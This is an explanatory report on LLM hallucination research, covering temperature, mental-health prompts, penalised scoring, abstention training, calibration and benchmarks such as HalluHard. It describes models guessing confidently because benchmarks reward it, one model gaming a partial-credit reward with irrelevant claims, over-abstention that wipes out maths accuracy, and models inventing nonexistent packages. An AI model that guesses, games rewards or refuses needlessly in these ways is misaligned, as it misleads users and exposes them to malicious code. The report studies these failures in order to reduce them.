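Here p_i is the probability of token i, τ is the temperature, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Dividing by a small τ widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. When τ is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software picks the highest-scoring token.

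In the earlier example of the Home Heating Grant, the savings limit was £10,000. Suppose a model assigns a score of 2 to the wrong figure, £6,000, and a score of 1 to the right one, and there are no other candidates.

| Temperature | Probability of £6,000 (wrong) | Probability of £10,000 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to zero makes this error certain. If the scores were reversed, it would remove a 27% chance of error. Temperature zero prevents occasional errors on questions the model usually answers correctly, but it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model scores highest. Likewise, a model that usually accepts "serum neurostatin" as a real test would probably still accept it at temperature zero.

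Asgari and colleagues ran their GPT-4 experiments at temperature zero, and the model still hallucinated. Extracting facts first increased hallucinations sixfold, so prompt and workflow design mattered even with almost no randomness. A low temperature is still useful for testing because two runs of the same prompt are more likely to match, which makes differences between prompts easier to see.

### Mental health questions with different contexts and tones

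The Mount Sinai team changed a detail in each case. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, looked at how people describe their situation. They built 2,075 mental health questions from four elements:

- User: details such as age, employment or being a carer
- Topic: one of ten areas, such as medication or suicidal crisis
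- Context: the circumstances behind the question, some of them from online support forums
- Tone: up to two of 12 labels, such as hopeless, confused or grateful

GPT-4o turned each combination into a message of up to 300 words, and experts screened the messages for plausibility. Llama 3.3 70B then answered the messages. Three annotators labelled each answer, and senior experts in medical informatics settled disagreements. Ni and colleagues do not describe the annotators as clinicians.

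Overall, 6.5% of answers contained a hallucination and 13.2% had an omission. The rates varied widely by topic.

| Topic | Questions | Answers with a hallucination | Answers with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 98 | 0% | 6.1% |

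More than a third of the answers to crisis questions lacked something important, but a service that tracked only hallucinations would rank these questions among the safer topics. The annotators counted missing safety guidance, such as a crisis contact, as an omission even if the user had not asked for it.

The paper's abstract links failures to both context and tone, but the evidence for context is stronger. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict which questions would lead to errors, and hopeless, anxious and confused tones were among its strongest predictors of omissions. They then matched each failed question with a successful one that was similar on three of the four elements (context, tone, topic and user background) and compared the fourth. Only context differed significantly between failures and successes. With only 76 matched pairs for hallucinations and 135 for omissions,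 the test could have missed a modest effect of tone.

The contexts that led to failures were slightly longer and harder to read. For omissions, they averaged about 22 words in the failures and 13 in the successes, and for hallucinations, about 22 and 17. These differences are too small to justify Ni and colleagues' description of long, complex narratives. Omissions were also associated with unclear pronouns, more subordinate clauses and more medical terms.

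Short questions could also fail by omitting details. For example, "How long does depression last?" leaves unclear whether the person means a single episode or a lifelong pattern, and whether treatment has begun. A suggested rewrite specified "a depressive episode" and the group of people concerned. Nobody tested whether the rewrites led to better answers.

GPT-4o proposed those rewrites while comparing failures with very similar successes. It rated ambiguity as the strongest feature of both hallucinations and omissions, and rated emotional distress higher for omissions. Strong distress could make a comforting reply more likely and leave less room for practical steps. These ratings are rough. Two people who rated a sample on a scale from 0 to 3 came within one point of each other 78% of the time, while random ratings would be that close 62.5% of the time. GPT-4o came within one point of the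 two people's average on 93% of ratings.

All the questions were artificial and only one model answered them, so the overall rates may not apply to real conversations or other assistants.

### Five procedures that GPT-5 judged for itself

Freeman and colleagues at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company, compared five prompt procedures on industrial tasks, such as diagnosing a faulty air conditioner. For each procedure, GPT-5-chat answered one fixed question 100 times with an ordinary prompt and 100 times with the procedure. The same model then judged whether the procedure's answer was better, the same or worse. The researchers revised four of the procedures and ran all five again, ten times each.

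| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse | Revised version | Better, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt until two answers agree | 75% | 18% | 7% | Find three flaws and correct them | 10 |
| Extract facts, then write the answer | 34% | 25% | 41% | Use the original request as a checklist | 8 |
| Split the task among four specialised prompts | 80% | 19% | 1% | Add a fifth prompt to resolve contradictions | 10 |
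| Add descriptions to the equipment data | 100% | 0% | 0% | Unchanged | 10 |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77% | 22% | 1% | Include only the relevant terms | 6 |

These percentages don't measure hallucination rates, because the judge combined accuracy, clarity and directness in one verdict. A clearer or more direct answer could win while containing just as many false claims as the other.

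Like the Llama judge in CitizenQuery-UK, GPT-5-chat may have favoured its own answers. The researchers randomised the order of the answers to avoid position bias, but their published template labels them "control" and "method", so the judge could still tell which one came from the new procedure. A person reviewed 20 of the equipment-data results and agreed that they were more useful, but found the judge too lenient about wordiness. The researchers report no similar check of the other four.

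The score for the equipment data was perfect because the model only had to repeat a diagnosis given in the added descriptions. The question was why the system was blowing warm air and how the compressor's state related to a valve. The descriptions said that the valve's jammed state "causes high superheat and compressor overheating". The procedure may work well for a service when someone has already written down the answer, but the score is little evidence that it helps with faults nobody has described.

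Repeating one question 100 times shows how much the answers to that question vary, but not whether a procedure works on other questions. The ten-run results are even weaker evidence, because a procedure that truly wins 80% of comparisons has about a one in nine chance of winning ten in a row. The specialised prompts' rise from 80% to ten out of ten may therefore be due to chance. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the revised results exploratory.

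Freeman and colleagues' most credible finding is that extracting facts before writing made answers worse more often than better, which fits what doctors found in Asgari and colleagues' consultation notes. They explain that the second step received only the extracted facts and not the original request. But this does not match the prompts printed in their appendix, where the first version already includes the original request. The revised prompt differs mainly in telling the model to use the request as a checklist, and the wording of that instruction may have helped.

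### What users and operators can change

Users can improve their own questions, but a system prompt can also help users who are distressed or do not know they are mistaken.

| Problem | What a user can do | What an operator can put in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A vague question | Say who it is about and give the relevant details | Ask for missing details before answering |
| A false detail | First ask whether the test, rule or condition exists | Treat the user's details as possibly wrong |
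| Missing safety advice | Ask when to seek urgent help | Always give crisis contacts when a message suggests danger |
| Unsupported claims in a summary | Compare the summary with the original | Use only the source, and mark missing information as "not mentioned" |

The evidence is better for some of these measures than for others. The Mount Sinai researchers directly tested a caution about false details and found large effects. They added it to the prompt with each case, so a user could type it too, but people seldom suspect their own premises. Asgari and colleagues tested source rules and lists of required details only in combination. Ni and colleagues recommend clarifying questions and automatic safety information but did not test either. Their advice for clearer questions rests on associations, so following it may improve an answer but is not guaranteed to.

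Some of these instructions conflict. If a patient mentions a test that does not exist, an assistant that gives medical advice should question it, but one that writes the consultation record should report what the patient said. Likewise, an assistant that summarises an asylum interview should not silently correct an unlikely statement, because the correction could remove the detail that the official needs to examine. An operator that runs both kinds of assistant therefore needs to write and test a separate system prompt for each.

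## Training models to say they do not know

A prompt can tell a model to admit ignorance, but training also affects how readily the model does so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, leaves errors on facts that appear too rarely to learn. It also argues that many of these errors survive later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) updated the argument for the journal *Nature* and added an experiment on four newer models.

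### Facts too rare to learn

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's.

The proof links generating true statements to recognising them. Any language model can serve as a crude test of truth: software accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Suppose that half of the statements in such a test are true and half are false. The researchers show that:

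error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, just as it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, its error rate in the test is near 50%, and nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

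For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The share of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many others are missing altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey were the only one seen of their species, there is about a one in five chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. The facts the model gets wrong are not necessarily the ones it saw once. The full formula has correction terms that would lower the 20% to about 18% for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

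The State Pension age appears on many web pages, while the savings limit for a small local grant may appear on only one. A model answering without documents is therefore likely to be much more reliable on the pension age.

Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that the titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that neural networks may store titles poorly compared with databases.

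Models also make mistakes about facts they can state correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a model may choose Einstein over Fermi for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", because Einstein's name often appears with that theory. In one experimental setting, models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Training a model to abstain when it lacks a fact may do little to prevent such errors.

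### Why guessing pays in most tests

OpenAI examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. When a test gives no credit for abstaining, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, according to OpenAI. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers.

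Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and which models to release, so the scoring affects how models behave. Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The remedy that OpenAI proposes is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

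p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. If the threshold were below 0.6, it should answer.

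| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 0.6 confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The penalty plays the same role as k in the first section, where k is the relative harm of a wrong answer. If k is 0.5 for a question about opening hours, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 33% sure. If k is 9 for a question about an asylum deadline, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

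With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the ranking on SimpleQA reverses. For every 100 questions, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, higher than both.

### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule makes it worthwhile to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

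The next table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

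The check prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. All four models scored higher with the check than without it at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of zero, the researchers told the models always to guess, so the models used the check to choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

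Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. An operator could therefore try stating the penalty for an error in the system prompt. But although all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, their scores without the check were negative at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

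### Training on new facts can increase hallucination

An earlier experiment suggests a risk in fine-tuning a model on a department's own rules to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

The researchers first asked the model each question 170 times with varying prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the model on other questions.

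The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after about 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and its answers to other questions were worse. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the test facts the model had originally known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

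In the equation the researchers fitted to their results, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned facts. It rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth that consisted of learned examples of facts the model already knew.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that each unknown example trains the model to give an answer that its existing knowledge does not support, which makes it more likely to do the same on other questions. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set, which fits this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the words in the new answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model trained on the £10,000 limit for the Home Heating Grant might therefore give the same figure for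 another benefit.

Stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the training set prevented most of the damage. The researchers also tried keeping the unknown questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown to the model, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

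The experiment used one model and very short answers, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or longer answers. The result gives public bodies a second reason to use retrieval for rules that change, in addition to GDS's point that GOV.UK changes too often for fine-tuning.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Training on fixed examples of "I don't know" requires researchers to decide in advance which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers the model generates during training, so the training can adapt as the model changes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

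For each training question, the model generates a group of answers. The training software then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. If a group has three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. If a group has three right answers and one "I don't know", the average is 0.75, so the abstention becomes less likely. A reward for accuracy alone gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the first group.

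The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and compared several methods. The model received retrieved documents in each case.

| Training method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning: imitating right answers, or "I don't know" if the model never got the question right | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
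| Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL more than halved the original model's wrong answers and increased its right ones. Training for accuracy alone gave 3.7 points more right answers than TruthRL, but 20 points more wrong ones. TruthRL's improvement also extended beyond CRAG. The average share of wrong answers across CRAG and three benchmarks not used in training fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

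Training can reduce right answers more when a model answers without documents. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave wrong answers to 61.4% of questions before training and 12.9% after, but its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

### Too many abstentions

A model trained to say "I don't know" may say it too often, even on subjects it handles well. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama abstained on 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. With TruthRL, the model abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and answered 84.6% correctly. An operator that fine-tunes a model to abstain therefore also needs to test it on questions outside the training subject.

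Training can also encourage or discourage abstention by changing the reward for it. Wei and colleagues tried three values for this reward, keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second column below gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
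| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers prefer a reward of zero because it gives the largest difference between the number of right and wrong answers. In that measure, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the reward of 0.5 is best, with a net score of 3.1 per 100 questions against −1.6 for a reward of zero. A developer who trains one model for everyone has to choose one weight for wrong answers, but the services that use the model may need different ones.

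### A reward for long answers

A long answer can be partly right, so the categories right, wrong and abstained do not suit it well. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a second model to compare the whole answer with web pages on the subject. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" was 1 if the pages contradicted nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise.

"I don't know" also earns 1 under this rule, so a model could get full marks by never answering. To prevent this, the training maximises the reward minus a penalty for changing the model:

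reward − β × D

D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The model gains a point when it replaces a wrong answer with an abstention, but replacing a right answer only adds to the penalty. When the researchers set β too low, the model produced very short, uninformative answers.

The method was compared with VeriScore, a reward based on the share of claims that the sources support. The figures are for Qwen3-8B answering without documents.

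| | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average score on ten tests of other abilities | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

With partial credit, the model could raise its VeriScore reward by adding true but irrelevant or obvious claims, which helps explain why its chat score fell. The binary reward had smaller drawbacks, including a drop from 87.2 to 85.2 on an instruction-following test.

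In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing false ones, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, the model abstained on 55% of questions after training, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess every time, it was right slightly more often than the original model, so the training had changed when it answered but had not erased its knowledge.

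Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, a relative reduction of 62%. The "44.4%" reduction in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points.

One weakness of the reward is that it does not require evidence for a claim. Like GDS's faithfulness measure, it can miss an invented fee if no retrieved page mentions fees. The model still improved a lot in this experiment. The final test of long answers counted unsupported claims as wrong, and their share fell.

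The main results of these two studies come from models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, which had very high error rates before the training. The same training would probably bring a smaller gain in a larger model that answers from official pages, because such a model makes fewer errors to begin with.

### Can a model judge its own confidence?

A threshold works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 92% confident in answers that are right 75% of the time. With a penalty of 9, the model will answer because its confidence is above the 90% threshold. But its true expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 9, or −1.5, so it should have abstained.

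The evidence on calibration is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. Both can be true because calibration depends on the kind of question and the stage of training. OpenAI reproduces results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Rewards based on human ratings may contribute to the decline, since raters often prefer confident answers.

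OpenAI replies that recognising one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough. A model therefore doesn't need to be large to abstain well, but abstaining is harder when it has partial knowledge.

The researchers also suggest testing what a model does instead of asking it how confident it is. A tester asks the model the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and compares the results. At a threshold of 90%, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right. If only 75% are, the operator knows the model is overconfident and can add a consistency check or set a stricter threshold. The operator should use questions from its own service, because a model that is well calibrated on general knowledge may be badly calibrated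 on benefit rules.

### Who has to change the scoring

Better scoring rules can change models only if developers use them. OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests will have little effect while hundreds of established benchmarks still reward guessing. It says those benchmarks should therefore state and apply penalties for wrong answers themselves. The consistency-check experiment supports part of this argument. The check lowered the usual accuracy score but raised every score that came with a stated rule, so a developer competing on the new scores would have a reason to adopt the check.

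Some developers and testers already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that works like the index by Jackson and colleagues. Both subtract one point for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. That is too low for questions where an error could lead someone to lose a benefit or a legal right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Their three categories also leave out useful responses between an answer and an abstention. GOV.UK Chat, for example, can answer part of a question or ask what the user means, and a simple score would have no obvious way to count either.

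A public body can run its own scoring of candidate models and prompts without waiting for the main benchmarks to change. It can set a separate penalty for wrong answers to each type of question it receives.

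## Larger and newer models, with and without web search

Larger and newer models have not always been more truthful, which matters to a public body considering waiting for better models instead of changing its prompts, documents or training. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model hallucinated more often than the older o1 on questions about people. o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones.

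In tests from 2026, larger and newer models usually hallucinate less. How much less depends heavily on the question and on whether the model can search the web.

### Conversations in which every claim needs a source

By late 2025, the leading models had almost reached the maximum score on some older tests. GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study of legal research tools.

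After the model answers an opening question, a second model plays the user and writes two follow-ups, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Except in programming conversations, the prompts include an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then evaluates up to five claims from each answer. It searches for the cited source, reads the full text where necessary, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One rejected claim cited the real SimpleQA paper as evidence that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the benchmark's answers must not change over time.

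Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for code that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The programming rate is therefore a share of answers, while the other three rates are shares of claims.

On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether the source was real and on 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on about 93% of each kind of decision.

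The rates below are high partly because of these rules. A claim fails if its legal citation has the wrong year or if the source only partially supports it. A model without web search must also cite from memory, which few ordinary users would ask it to do for every sentence. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an assistant misleads people.

### What size, newer versions and search change

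| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85% | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 54% | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38% | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
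| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30% | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% |

Within each model family, the larger models hallucinated less. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had an average hallucination rate 13 points lower. Web search made a larger difference, halving the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cutting it by almost 16 points for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. An operator whose assistant lacks web search would probably gain more from adding it than from waiting for the next version of the model.

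Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false statements about real ones. The next table splits the failures on the research questions by check, and one claim can fail both.

| Model | Source not as cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
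| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real paper, but about half of its claims went beyond what the paper supported. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that cannot open a paper may have only the title and a short extract to work from. Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages, which are easier to read, and this probably explains part of its lead. General assistants that search the web could have the same problem with government guidance that exists only as a PDF.

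Two of the rates rose with search. Claude's rate on programming questions went from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on law questions went from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that search helped with those questions, so an operator should measure its effect on each type of question separately. These models also searched the open web, which is less reliable than the official site used in the Japanese cancer trial.

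### More reasoning helps some models

Developers often let the operator choose how much a model reasons before it answers. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8%, no better than its ordinary model at 75.8%.

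Turning reasoning on therefore helped GPT-5.2 a lot with law, but raising the level further had no consistent effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads to longer and more detailed answers, which create more opportunities for error. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different authorities without reasoning and 920 at the high setting. On the medical questions, reasoning made almost no difference even to GPT-5.2. Reasoning takes time and costs money, so it makes sense for an operator to test the low setting first.

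Temperature had little effect. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1, which is consistent with the explanation of temperature in the section on clinical prompts.

### How earlier errors return

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The assistant sends the whole conversation back to the model at each turn, so an invented source in the first answer becomes part of the input for the next one. Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later in the research conversations.

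| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

Repetition is unlikely to be the only cause of the rise, since most incorrect references did not reappear in later turns. The model playing the user had instructions to ask specific questions, and narrow questions about a legal case or a paper are harder to answer from memory. Hallucination rates fell in later turns for programming, where a narrower question usually means a smaller task.

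The invented Home Heating Grant shows how repetition could harm a citizen. If an assistant's first answer mentions a false form, HG7, she will naturally ask where to send it, and the model may supply an address. Starting a new chat removes the form from the model's input, which is another reason for GDS's advice to clear the chat before changing subject.

### Why a model can know more and still guess

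The models in HalluHard all date from 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes results for newer ones on AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues described in the first section. Models answer its questions from memory. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero on its index of right answers minus wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

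GPT-6 Astra later led Artificial Analysis' ranking with a score of 44. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless leads the new version with 67, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its score of 67 therefore means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not get right, is about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is third with 8%.

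The most accurate model is therefore far from the best at declining questions it can't answer correctly. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%.

This is partly because, as a model learns more, the questions it still fails to answer correctly become fewer and harder. Its hallucination rate on those questions can stay high or even rise while its total number of wrong answers falls. By the figures in the first section, GPT-5 answered about half of the original questions wrongly, while Fable 5.2 answers only 12% of a harder set wrongly.

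Partial knowledge is another likely cause. Fan and colleagues asked models the same short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models mostly abstained on the invented items and guessed more on the real ones. They suggest that the training data contains a few traces of an obscure item, enough to make a guess plausible, but none of an invented one. A model trained on more text has partial knowledge of more subjects. Training that rewards guessing, described in the previous section, then makes it more likely to answer than to abstain.

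If Gemini 4 Argon answered 60% of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 4% would mean that it got only about 2% wrong. Fable 5.2 would give 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so Gemini would be the better choice whenever a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good. An operator that chooses the model with the highest accuracy could therefore easily pick the wrong one for questions about tax penalties or asylum deadlines. Both models would make fewer errors if given the official pages, and their ranking might change.

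### Impossible requests to write code

*Refusing the Impossible*, the September 2026 study of computer code, is one of the few to directly compare how much errors depend on the model and how much on what people ask it. It tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 270 programming requests written to be impossible and 91 similar requests that were possible. Some of the impossible requests asked for something mathematically proven to be impossible, and others named a package (ready-made code that programmers install) that does not exist.

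The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In most of the rest, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused a possible request only once in 1,547 answers.

| Model size | Mathematical and logical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
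| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Size helped most where a model could reason from a general rule, and less with arbitrary facts such as whether a particular software package exists. Nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", but 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave installation commands, made-up settings and a security tip. Criminals can publish harmful code under such invented names, and a programmer who follows the model's instructions may then install it.

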